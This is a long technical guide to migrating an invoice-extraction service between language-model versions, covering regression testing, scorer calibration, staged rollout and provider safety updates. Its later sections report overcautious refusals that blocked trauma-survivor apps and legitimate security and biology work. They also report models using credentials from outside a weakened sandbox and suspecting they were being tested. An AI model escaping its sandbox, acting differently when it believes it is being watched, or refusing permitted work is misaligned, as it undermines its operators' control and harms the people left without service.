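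*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern in smaller open-weight models, using 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and ten answers to each. Qwen 3's average accuracy was 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but it did reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics. Cacioli also compared the two Llama models using a single answer to each question at a temperature of 0. This comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were unreliable.

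Cacioli's counts of changed Llama questions are inconsistent, adding up to 426 in one passage and 591 in another. For Qwen, Cacioli shuffled the version labels and reported that chance could explain the 254 deteriorations. But the shuffling seems to have moved each question's ten answers together, which can reverse the direction of a change without removing it. The typical reliable change in Qwen was nine answers out of ten, which is very unlikely to be random.

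Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes a test closer to office work, in which each model attempted 711 tasks, such as refunds and support tickets, five times each. A run succeeded only if the database ended in exactly the right state. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 4 points below GPT-5.5, although it had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public benchmarks for agents. In one failed task, the model correctly calculated a refund of $662 and then issued $697. Toloka sells AI evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks aren't enough. It also tested the two generations months apart, so a change in the serving stack might explain part of the gap. Still, the refund example shows why people running a service that lets a model write to a database should test the records it leaves as well as its replies.

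### Trying to predict the regressions

If a builder could tell which invoices a new model was likely to get wrong, the service could send those invoices to the old model or to a person. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a signal that would predict such errors. They tested open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

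The new model's confidence in its answer was the best signal for multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.85 (guessing scores 0.5) among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but a developer wouldn't know which new inputs the old model would get right. Across all questions, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often, but no signal was best for every task and update.

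Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, 1.8 points (about three problems) on a test of 164 programming problems. They chose which risk signal to use after seeing the results. Many of the signals require data from inside the model, which hosted APIs don't provide, and the fallback works only until the provider retires the old model.

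Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the builder shouldn't test only the difficult invoices either, because a new model can be consistently wrong on inputs its predecessor handled easily. When the researchers ran the same inputs 20 times, 64% of regressions occurred where the model gave the same answer every time.

### Writing the acceptance test

Chishti and colleagues propose that builders write down measurable rules for how the model must behave, which they call a "production contract". A "compatibility gate" then blocks any model that breaks the rules until someone reviews it. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, return correctly formatted JSON every time and commit no security violations. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and they leave better ways of setting them to future research.

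Ma and colleagues recommend setting pass marks for groups of similar cases, because individual predictions change too often for every change to count as a failure. In their data from the software site GitHub, 90% of the regressions involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. An overall average would have understated the damage to these cases, which mattered most. The invoice service can use group pass marks for most purposes and add stricter rules for individual invoices where an error would be expensive.

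*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases for a test that runs after every change, with about 100 as the practical minimum for a new application and more where the risks are higher. Since the invoice service schedules payments without review, 300 would be a sensible start. The builder should draw most of them at random from recent months, limit how many come from any one supplier, and add the invoices behind past errors. Somebody then has to check the correct fields by hand.

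The following marks assume ten runs of every invoice on both models:

| What the test covers | Invoices | Pass mark for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Total, tax and currency | 100 | No invoice falls from 10 correct runs to 5 or fewer; at most 5 more wrong replies in 1,000 than the old model |
| Dates, with 40 invoices that show two | 80 | No invoice falls from 10 correct runs to 5 or fewer; at most 8 more wrong replies in 800 |
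| Supplier and invoice number | 80 | At most 16 more wrong replies in 800 |
| Unusual documents, such as credit notes and invoices with no total | 40 | No invented total in any run |
| Format | All 300 | Valid JSON with the agreed fields in all 3,000 replies |
| Speed and cost | All 300 | Within the limits set for the service |

The small allowances are needed because an equally good model would do slightly worse than the old one about half the time by chance. The builder can check the marks by running the old model twice and comparing the results. If the old model fails, the marks are too strict. At the prices used earlier, 3,000 replies would cost about $1.74 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $83 with GPT-6 Astra, so preparing the invoices will probably cost more than running the models on them.

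The test should measure cost because a replacement model can use more tokens for the same job. In Xu and Wu's data, Sol generated 48% more output tokens than GPT-5.5 on IFBench.

The builder should also hold back about 100 of the 300 invoices while adjusting the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may become fitted to the test invoices, which would make the final score too high. Tests of refusals and misuse belong in a separate set.

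### Scoring format and content separately

The program should first score each reply exactly as the accounting software would receive it. It should then remove any text around the JSON, convert dates and numbers to a standard form and score the values again. If only the first score falls, a small change to the prompt or code may be enough. If both fall, the new model is misreading invoices, which may be harder to fix.

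For the second score, the program can safely remove an introductory sentence, but it should mark ambiguous values as wrong unless the reply makes their meaning clear. For example, "03/04/2026" could mean 3 April or 4 March, and "1.249" could be a little over one or, in German notation, more than a thousand.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with industrial equipment, similarly recommends replaying recorded faults after every model update and accepting the model if an independent checker approves its decisions, even if their wording has changed. It also recommends keeping the output format fixed, on the grounds that a new model is more likely to break the format than to reason worse.

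Format checks are also an easy way to narrow down a list of candidates. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team began with 11 models that had already passed checks on privacy, licensing and cost. Two of these, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, couldn't reliably produce the XML that the product needed, so the team dropped them before measuring whether their answers were correct. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it, and Verint eventually chose the model as the main replacement.

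### Calibrating an automatic scorer

A program can compare totals and dates with the correct values, but supplier names are harder to check. "Müller GmbH" and "Mueller" may be the same company, while two separate firms in the same corporate group may have almost identical names. The builder might use another language model to decide which names match, but that model will also make mistakes.

Casey and colleagues measured such mistakes by marking a sample of answers by hand and comparing the results with those of five automatic scorers. On the company's own test set, they estimated that the best scorer passed 90% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones. A scorer meant to measure relevance passed 81% of each, so its results were no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

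Once the builder knows these two rates, a standard correction gives the true share of correct answers. If the scorer passes a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones:

true share correct = (share passed − w) / (r − w)

For instance, people might check 100 replies about supplier names and find 80 right and 20 wrong. If the scorer passed 76 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, *r* is 0.95 and *w* is 0.20. A new model whose replies pass 90% of the time is then right about 93% of the time:

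(0.90 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 0.93

The estimate of *w* comes from only 20 wrong replies, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.44. That uncertainty alone would put the model's accuracy anywhere from about 90% to 94%. Verint's team had to drop an entire test set because it had too few wrong answers to calibrate the scorers. A builder can avoid this shortage by adding extra doubtful-looking replies to the sample that people check.

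Casey and colleagues use a different formula, which treats any answer as equally likely to be right or wrong before the scorer checks it. This pulls the accuracy estimates towards 50%. On the company's test set, the scorer passed 82% of Qwen3-32B's answers. Their method put the model's true accuracy at 61%, while the standard correction would put it at about 84%. Their method still ranks the models in the same order, but its percentages would be misleading as pass marks for a service that is nearly always right.

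Both formulas assume that the scorer makes the same mistakes with every model, so the sample for human checking should include replies from both the old and new models. The people checking the replies also need written rules. Verint's three assessors sometimes disagreed, and one of them approved a wrong answer after misreading the source text.

If the scorer is a language model, the builder should pin it and recalibrate it after any change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 produced a regression rate of 22.6%, and moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a rate of 4.8% or 11.5%, depending on the judging method. The builder shouldn't replace the scorer and the invoice model at the same time.

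### How many invoices are enough

Testing on the 300 selected invoices can reveal large problems, but it can't show that a new model is as accurate as the old one in everyday use. If the old model misreads one invoice in a thousand and the new one misreads two, the new model would misread fewer than one invoice, on average, in a random sample of 300.

A larger comparison needn't involve much manual work, because the service already has the old model's answers in its logs. The builder can run recent invoices through the new model and ask people to check only those where the two models disagree, without telling them which answer came from which. If the new model is wrong and the old one right on *b* invoices, and the reverse is true on *c* invoices, the change in the error rate over *n* invoices is roughly:

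(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c) / n

With 5,000 invoices and four disagreements in each direction, the best estimate is no change, with a margin of error of 0.11 percentage points. At 10,000 invoices a day, the new model could still make 11 more mistakes a day than the present ten. With 25,000 invoices and 20 disagreements in each direction, the margin falls to about five mistakes a day. The new model's replies would cost about $15 if it is GPT-5.6 Luna and $690 if it is GPT-6 Astra.

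The pass mark should apply to the unfavourable end of this range. A test of 20 invoices would hardly ever find a significant decline, so a rule that accepts any model without one would make small tests easier to pass. Casey and colleagues' written rule excludes models with a measurable decline, but they were stricter in practice. They rejected Amazon's Nova Lite, even though their best estimate was a slight improvement, because the range of plausible results included a decline of almost 5 points. The invoice builder could accept a model if the range rules out more than five extra mistakes a day, and test more invoices if it doesn't.

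This comparison misses invoices that both models read wrongly in the same way. Those mistakes wouldn't be regressions, but the hand-checked set might reveal them.

### Failures the test will miss

A test built from past invoices doesn't include next month's new suppliers. Chishti and colleagues note that ordinary software testing has established ways to measure how much of a program the tests cover, but nobody has an equivalent for requests written in natural language. A passing score therefore applies only to invoices like those in the test.

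Testing can also miss very rare errors. Even if none of 25,000 invoices had a total a hundred times too large, by the rule of three there could still be about one such error a day. The checks on live invoices therefore have to stay in place after the model passes. A limit on the size of payments made without human approval would protect against the most expensive mistakes.

The test also can't cover changes the provider makes to the serving stack afterwards. To watch for those, the builder can run 100 of the test invoices through the new model each day as probes, with its acceptance test scores as the baseline for alarms.

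## Adapting the application and switching over

Suppose the builder wants to replace Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. If they change only the identifier, every request will fail, because the service still sets the temperature to 0. The settings, the prompt and the code that reads the replies must suit the new model before the acceptance test can give a fair result. After that, the builder needs a way to move the service's 10,000 daily invoices to the new model without risking them all at once.

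### Requests and replies

Sonnet 5.5 also rejects `top_p` and `top_k`, the two related settings that Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 removed along with `temperature`. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists many other changes, and these could affect a service that extracts fields:

| What worked with Sonnet 4.6 | What happens with Sonnet 5.5 | What to change |
|---|---|---|
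| A temperature of 0 | Error | Remove the setting |
| No thinking (reasoning before the answer) unless requested | Thinking by default | Turn it off with `between_tools`, or allow more output tokens |
| Reading the answer from the first block of the reply | A thinking block may come first | Select blocks by type |
| Forcing the model to call a particular tool | Error | Mark the tool as strict and ask for it in the prompt |
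| A fixed budget of thinking tokens | Error | Choose an effort level by testing two or three |

The errors are easy to find because they appear on the first request. The new default for thinking can cause problems that are harder to notice. The output token limit now covers thinking as well as the answer, so a service that allows 300 tokens for a 150-token reply could get JSON that breaks off halfway. Some programs get structured data by defining a tool whose inputs are the invoice fields and forcing the model to call it. Sonnet 5.5 can answer without calling the tool, so these programs have to handle that case.

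Removing the temperature setting can also change the answers. In the earlier example of an invoice with two dates, the model chose the issue date only 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, with a 2-point gap in scores. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead of the temperature setting. If an instruction to use the issue date widened the gap to 6 points, the model would choose correctly about 99.8% of the time.

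Other providers have made similar changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects custom values for temperature and `top_p`, and programs that use tools have to call it through the newer Responses API. It also doesn't return log probabilities, so builders who move to it can no longer track them to detect changes. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard and for prompts stored on its platform. This is a good reason to keep prompts and tests in the application's own code.

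The old and new models will run side by side for a while, so the builder should store a complete set of settings for each: identifier, API version, parameters, prompt and parser. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Anthropic's October API version works only with Claude 4.7 and later models, so requests to Sonnet 4.6 must still use the old version.

### Token counts and cost

Sonnet 5.5 has a newer tokenizer, which produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than Sonnet 4.6's does. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Migration guide* gives Sonnet 4.6's prices as $3 and $15, and warns that the cost of a request won't fall in proportion. For the invoice service's 20 million input and 1.5 million output tokens a day, the calculation is:

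Sonnet 4.6: 20 × $3 + 1.5 × $15 = $82.50

Sonnet 5.5: 26 × $2 + 1.95 × $10 = $71.50

The price per token falls by a third, but the daily bill falls by only 13%. Thinking could easily cancel that saving, since an average of 110 thinking tokens per invoice would cost $11 a day. Scans would become more expensive because Sonnet 5.5 reads images at higher resolution. An image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, so it costs about two thirds more despite the lower price per token.

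### Prompts written for the old model

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe changing the language models that their company, Tursio, uses in its search software to turn questions into database queries. The software's prompts passed all of the company's regression tests with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer inferred steps that the prompts left out, such as sorting by date when a user asked about "the last three months". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that the software couldn't read.

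The team rewrote the prompts with explicit format rules and more examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. For later migrations, they put together 110 questions based on production use, including ones with implied filters or unusual wording. They run these questions on a new model, rewrite only the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the regression tests and add any new failures to the set. Tripathi and colleagues report that their first migration took a couple of months and that this procedure takes a couple of weeks.

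The return to 100% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team measured the improvement with the same tests they had used to revise the prompts. They report no results on questions they had held back. Some prompts also grew from a few lines to a page. An extra 400 tokens of instructions would cost the invoice service $8 a day with Sonnet 5.5.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, tried to automate the rewriting. They define the loss from keeping an old prompt as:

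(new model's score with the old model's best prompt) − (new model's score with its own best prompt)

PromptBridge first searches for good prompts for both models on a set of practice tasks. GPT-5 then compares the pairs of prompts, describes how they differ, and uses the description to rewrite prompts for other tasks. The researchers tested it on programming problems, moving from GPT-4o to three other models. These are the percentages solved, with the lowest score among three other automatic methods for comparison:

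| New model | Test | Old prompt | PromptBridge | Lowest of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HumanEval | 92.3 | 97.2 | 92.7 |
| o3 | CodeContests | 48.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| o4-mini | HumanEval | 96.5 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| o4-mini | CodeContests | 40.1 | 58.8 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HumanEval | 68.7 | 79.9 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | CodeContests | 20.2 | 23.8 | 19.0 |

PromptBridge beat the old prompt every time in these tests, but other automatic rewriting sometimes made results much worse. On CodeContests, the harder test, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. GPT-4o had solved only 5.5% of the problems, so o3 was a large improvement even with the old prompt. PromptBridge was less useful in a system of four cooperating agents. When the researchers moved only the planning agent to Llama, the system solved 92.1% of the HumanEval problems with the old prompt and 87.2%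 with the rewritten one.

Casey and colleagues tried five new prompts for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in Verint's question-answering system, and none was clearly better overall than the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. The version from Amazon's own optimisation tool lowered estimated accuracy on one test set by 3.3 points. Prompts already tuned closely to one model may carry over less well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test that swapped such prompts among 11 models, and accuracy averaged 1.4% below what the receiving models had achieved before the swap.

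The study most similar to invoice processing is Amazon's *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted product details such as colour and size into JSON, using 128,000 labelled examples. They divided each prompt into the task description, the output structure and the conventions of a particular model, and let a program rewrite only the last two. They conclude that the task description transfers reliably, but they left it unchanged, so they didn't test whether rewriting it would help.

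The gains were small. With Nova Lite, the F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong values, rose from 75.1% to 76.5%. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it rose from 76.9% to 77.5%, while the cost per request rose from 5.1 cents to 16.2, which would add about $1,100 a day at 10,000 requests a day. Venkataraman and colleagues also report that automation cut the work from 60 person-days per model to 2. They give the same 60 days for all five models in the comparison, which suggests that the figure is a rough estimate.

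The invoice builder should therefore start with the old prompt and fix only what fails the acceptance test, beginning with the output format. They should also try deleting instructions that compensated for the old model's weaknesses. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, telling Claude Opus 5 to check its work, as developers did with earlier models, makes it check too much.

### Fine-tuned models

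A customer can't move a fine-tuned model to a new base model just by changing the model name, because fine-tuning altered the weights of the old base model. Customers who have fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will lose their fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down the originals. They may not be able to train replacements at OpenAI, which has already closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and won't let existing ones start new training jobs after 6 January.

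The customer keeps the training data. They can put a few examples in the prompt of a newer model and use others to test whether it does the job without fine-tuning. If it doesn't, they can train an open-weight model on the same data. Either way, they should start early, since Kim found that migrations of fine-tuned models took far more code than other migrations.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the meaning of a text. Programs use embeddings for search by comparing the directions of two vectors *a* and *b*:

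similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The invoice service might store a vector for every past invoice to help find duplicates.

Each embedding model represents meanings with different vectors, so vectors from different models aren't comparable. As a simplified example, an old model might represent "refund" as (1, 0) and "delivery" as (0, 1), while a new one does the reverse. Either model works on its own. But if the program embeds a search for "refund" with the new model and compares it with the old vectors, it will find the documents about deliveries.

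A database may not report an error when it contains embeddings from two different models. Google's *Embeddings* shows that `gemini-embedding-001` and `gemini-embedding-2` both produce vectors of 3,072 numbers by default, so a database would accept a mixture. Apidog's *What is Gemini Embedding 2* warns that the two are incompatible and that customers have to embed their whole dataset again. The calling code may also need changes. `gemini-embedding-2` returns one combined vector for a plain list of texts, whereas the older model returns one for each text.

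The computing cost is usually modest. A million documents of 1,000 tokens each contain 1,000 million tokens:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of a million documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* | $0.02 | $20 |
| OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* | $0.13 | $130 |
| LLM Gateway's *Gemini Embedding 2* | $0.20 | $200 |

The changeover takes more planning. The builder should create a second index while the old one stays in use, add new documents to both, and switch searches only when the new index is complete. A million vectors of 3,072 four-byte numbers each take up about 12 gigabytes, and the service needs room for two sets. The builder also has to recalibrate any similarity threshold, such as the score above which the service flags a duplicate.

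The builder also needs the original texts, and has to finish re-embedding them before the old embedding model retires. After that date the stored vectors still exist, but the program can't embed a new search to compare with them. *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a developer's post on Google's forum, reports that requests to both models had begun to fail. Google Cloud plans to retire another model, `text-embedding-005`, on 1 April 2027.

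### What an abstraction layer saves

An abstraction layer lets a builder change providers without rewriting requests, and it can also handle small changes to a provider's rules. When Anthropic stopped some models from accepting both `temperature` and `top_p` in the same request, Vercel updated its toolkit to drop `top_p` and issue a warning, according to the release note *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/anthropic@3.0.6*. Programs that sent both kept running, but without the `top_p` value their developers had set. A builder who uses such a layer should log its warnings and treat new ones as failures during testing.

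The layer can't make models behave alike. OpenRouter, a gateway, warns in its migration checklist for Claude Opus 5 that requests with no reasoning settings now run with reasoning on. The builder still has to adjust prompts and token limits, repeat the acceptance test and recompute embeddings. The invoice service makes one simple kind of request, so a small function written for it would save almost as much work as a general layer and leave fewer components to update.

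### Agents that are still working

An invoice takes seconds to process, so one model can handle it from start to finish. An agent that investigates disputed payments might work on a case for days, and if the application switches models partway through, the new model continues from the old one's messages.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of switching models mid-conversation, using nine models. One model wrote all but the last turn of a conversation and another wrote the last, and the researchers compared the result with a conversation written entirely by the second model. In a test of following accumulated instructions, the changes ranged from a fall of 7.6 points (GPT-5 nano followed by Claude Haiku 4.5) to a gain of 13.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed by GPT-5 nano). Of the 72 pairs, 18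 showed a statistically significant change, while chance alone would produce about four.

Ordinary upgrades between models from the same company had smaller effects. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash changed the score by 1 point, and moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.2 lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that wasn't significant at the 5% level. The study covered only 200 short conversations per test, so it can't show what happens to an agent after hundreds of steps. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the new model before switching, recording which model wrote each turn, and watching the first turns after a switch.

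Switching models may also lose earlier reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can read thinking blocks from Sonnet 5 and earlier models, but not from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic's API drops the blocks that a model can't read and still returns a success code. Switching back can lose reasoning too, since Claude Haiku 4.5 can't use blocks from Sonnet 5.5. Some agents consult a second model as an adviser, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to update the adviser's model name as well.

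The safest arrangement is to let each case finish on the model that started it and give new cases to the new model. If cases can take ten days and the old model retires on 17 February, the builder should stop giving it new cases by 7 February. If a case is still open near the retirement date, the builder should restart it on the new model from a written summary that a person has checked, instead of switching models halfway through a step.

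### Running both models and raising the share

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before moving live traffic. The invoice service can do this by sending a copy of each live invoice to Sonnet 5.5 for three days, while only Sonnet 4.6's answers go to the accounting program. This costs about $215 with thinking turned off, and the 30,000 pairs of answers can also serve as the large comparison in the acceptance test. If the application is an agent, the copy running on the new model must not be able to send emails or change records, or those actions will happen twice.

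The staged rollout can then follow the dates in the earlier schedule:

| Dates in 2027 | Share on Sonnet 5.5 | Invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 19 January | 0%, copies only | 10,000 copies |
| 20 to 26 January | 5% | 500 |
| 27 to 29 January | 25% | 2,500 |
| 30 January to 2 February | 50% | 5,000 |
| From 3 February | 100% | 10,000 |

The program should choose invoices at random but consistently. For example, it can use each invoice's internal ID to compute a number from 0 to 99, then send invoices that get 0 to 4 to the new model. A retried invoice then goes to the same model as before. The other 95% of invoices go to the old model and act as a comparison group. If both models start failing more often on the same day, the likely cause is the invoices or the service's own code.

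The builder should write down the stop conditions before the rollout starts, when nobody is yet under pressure to finish it. Venkataraman and colleagues set a similar rule for prompts, keeping the last stable version if a new one fails format checks or scores too far below it. For the invoice service, these conditions would send all invoices back to Sonnet 4.6:

- The new model fails the automatic checks more often than the limits below allow.
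- It misreads a total that Sonnet 4.6 reads correctly, and the mistake reaches a payment.
- The cost per invoice is more than 20% above the figure from the acceptance test.

The person on duty should be able to set the share to zero without releasing new code or asking for permission.

### How long a 5% share takes to reveal a problem

Suppose 99% of Sonnet 4.6's replies pass the automatic checks on format, dates and totals, a slightly lower rate than in the earlier example. If Sonnet 5.5 manages only 98%, its 500 invoices a day will produce about 10 failures instead of 5. On a single day, chance could easily hide that difference. The table shows limits that an equally good model would reach no more than 5% of the time:

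| Days at 5% | Failures expected at 99% | Failures expected at 98% | Stop at | Chance of catching the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 23 | 92% |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% |

The fall would therefore probably be visible after two days and almost certainly after four. Three days is a reasonable minimum, and a full week also covers suppliers who send invoices only on certain weekdays. If the builder applies the limits on each of the first three days, the chance of stopping a good model rises to at most 11%, which is acceptable because a false alarm causes only a delay. With a 1% share, reaching the same 1,500 invoices would take 15 days.

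Errors that pass the automatic checks are much harder to detect during the rollout. If the new model doubled the rate of misread invoices from one in 1,000 to two, sending it 5% of invoices would give a 90% chance of detecting the increase only after about 24 days, and only if people checked all 12,000 of those invoices by hand. The rollout is therefore a poor substitute for the acceptance test.

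### When rollback ends

The builder can go back to the old model only while it still answers:

time available for rollback = retirement date − date of the full switch

In this schedule, the service has 14 days between the full switch on 3 February and the earliest possible retirement of the old model on 17 February. A builder who switches on the last day has no time to switch back, so even if a fault shows up within hours, the only options are to repair the new setup or stop paying invoices.

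Some faults take longer than two weeks to appear. For instance, suppliers may send unusual credit notes only at the end of the month. Under this schedule, the new model handles half of the invoices at the end of January. If the rollout began on 3 February instead, the old model would be retired before the next month-end.

Rollback also requires the old prompt, parser and settings, so the builder should keep them deployable and test the rollback once during the rollout. On Bedrock, the service should also keep sending a few invoices to the old model to avoid losing access to it. Rolling back doesn't correct records the new model has already written, so the service has to label each record with the model that produced it and be able to process those invoices again.

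Once Sonnet 4.6 is retired, the fallback has to be another model. The runner-up from the acceptance test is the obvious choice, provided the builder keeps its prompt and settings and runs the daily probes on it too.

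## Handling updates made for safety

The schedule for leaving Sonnet 4.6 assumes the builder has ten weeks. A provider that finds a safety problem may act much faster, by tightening a filter overnight or withdrawing a model early. Either step can break a legitimate application. But staying on an old model is also risky, because attacks that no longer work on newer models may still work on it.

### How new refusals reach a pinned application

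A request can fail on safety grounds in two main ways. The model may have learned in training to refuse it, and pinning preserves that behavior because it is part of the weights. Or a classifier that screens requests may block it, and the provider can retune the classifier without changing the pinned snapshot.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Anthropic expects the classifiers around it to keep blocking "some benign or borderline uses out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the wide safety margin of that model's cybersecurity filters as temporary. When Anthropic narrows the margin, customers will get fewer wrong refusals from the same model identifier.

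| Where the provider makes the change | Does pinning keep it out? | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, until the provider redirects or retires the snapshot | A refusal in ordinary text where the JSON should be |
| Classifier or content filter | No | A refusal code, or an answer from another model |
| Checks on the customer's account | No | Refusals on one account but not on another |
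| System prompt of the provider's own app | The change doesn't reach direct API calls | Nothing new |

Builders often get no warning of such changes. None of the nine providers in the scorecard ties its content policy to a model version, and Abraham and Bucknall found only two that flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. They propose that providers log every change to a classifier, system prompt or router within a fixed period. Such a log would help builders trace a sudden rise in refusals, but it wouldn't give them time to test, because the provider could publish the entry after making the change.

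### The Gemini safety settings in May 2025

Google's Gemini API lets developers set how strictly it filters explicit material, hate speech and other sensitive content. In May 2025, Jack Darcy, a software developer and security researcher, reported that these settings had stopped working. Darcy's applications turned survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, the new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused this material even when developers had set the filters to allow it.

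Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the applications, and that some had got stuck in the middle of intake interviews with clients. Another developer's app, InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, had started telling users that their experiences were too explicit to process.

Google confirmed it knew of the report but didn't explain the change. Developers were also waiting for an answer about the redirect of the March preview, and one added "Still silence from Google" to the title of the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*.

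Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a filter was ignoring the developers' settings or the new model had learned to refuse. A post on Google's forum about what seems to be the same application, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, fits learned refusal better, because it describes refusals and empty boilerplate with every filter turned off, and filter settings can't remove a refusal the model has learned. The evidence for the change comes from developers' accounts. Neither they nor Google published refusal rates for the two versions.

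One person replied that the model was a preview, meant for testing and not production. That is a fair criticism of the choice of model, but choosing the older preview would not have helped for long. After Google's redirect, a program that still called the March name would have received the same refusals. A second model from another provider, already tested on the same kind of account, might have kept the service running.

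### Blocked security and biology work in 2026

Anthropic offers its Mythos-class models in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for approved organisations. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. It said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so a security company can learn very little from it about its own requests, many of which could concern the subjects the safeguards are meant to catch.

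Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and most biology research tasks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks, and Claude Opus 5 answers the biology ones. A builder who tests Fable on a mixture of these tasks could therefore be scoring three models, so the test should record which model wrote each answer.

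In early testing in Anthropic's own applications, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three quarters of the earlier blocks:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. But the percentages include both correct and mistaken blocks, so they don't show how many legitimate requests still fail.

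Anthropic tries to accommodate legitimate users by checking who they are. At first, it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November, organisations could apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

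OpenAI also seems to have different levels of access. It will shut down `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview` on 1 February 2027 and lists the replacement as "The most capable cyber model available to you".

A company that sells security tools should apply for access before it starts testing a new model, since approval is of little use if it comes after the old model is retired. Anthropic's two programmes would not have helped Darcy, whose work was in neither field.

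### What a pinned model misses

The largest measured difference between versions comes from a test of agents in which Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. A company whose agent can reach its files and passwords would have good reason to update from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

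Kovacs (2026) points out in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that these were controlled tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, the new model's output also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement could therefore be smaller in practice. The improvement also matters little to the invoice service, whose model only receives and returns text and has no tools to reach anything else.

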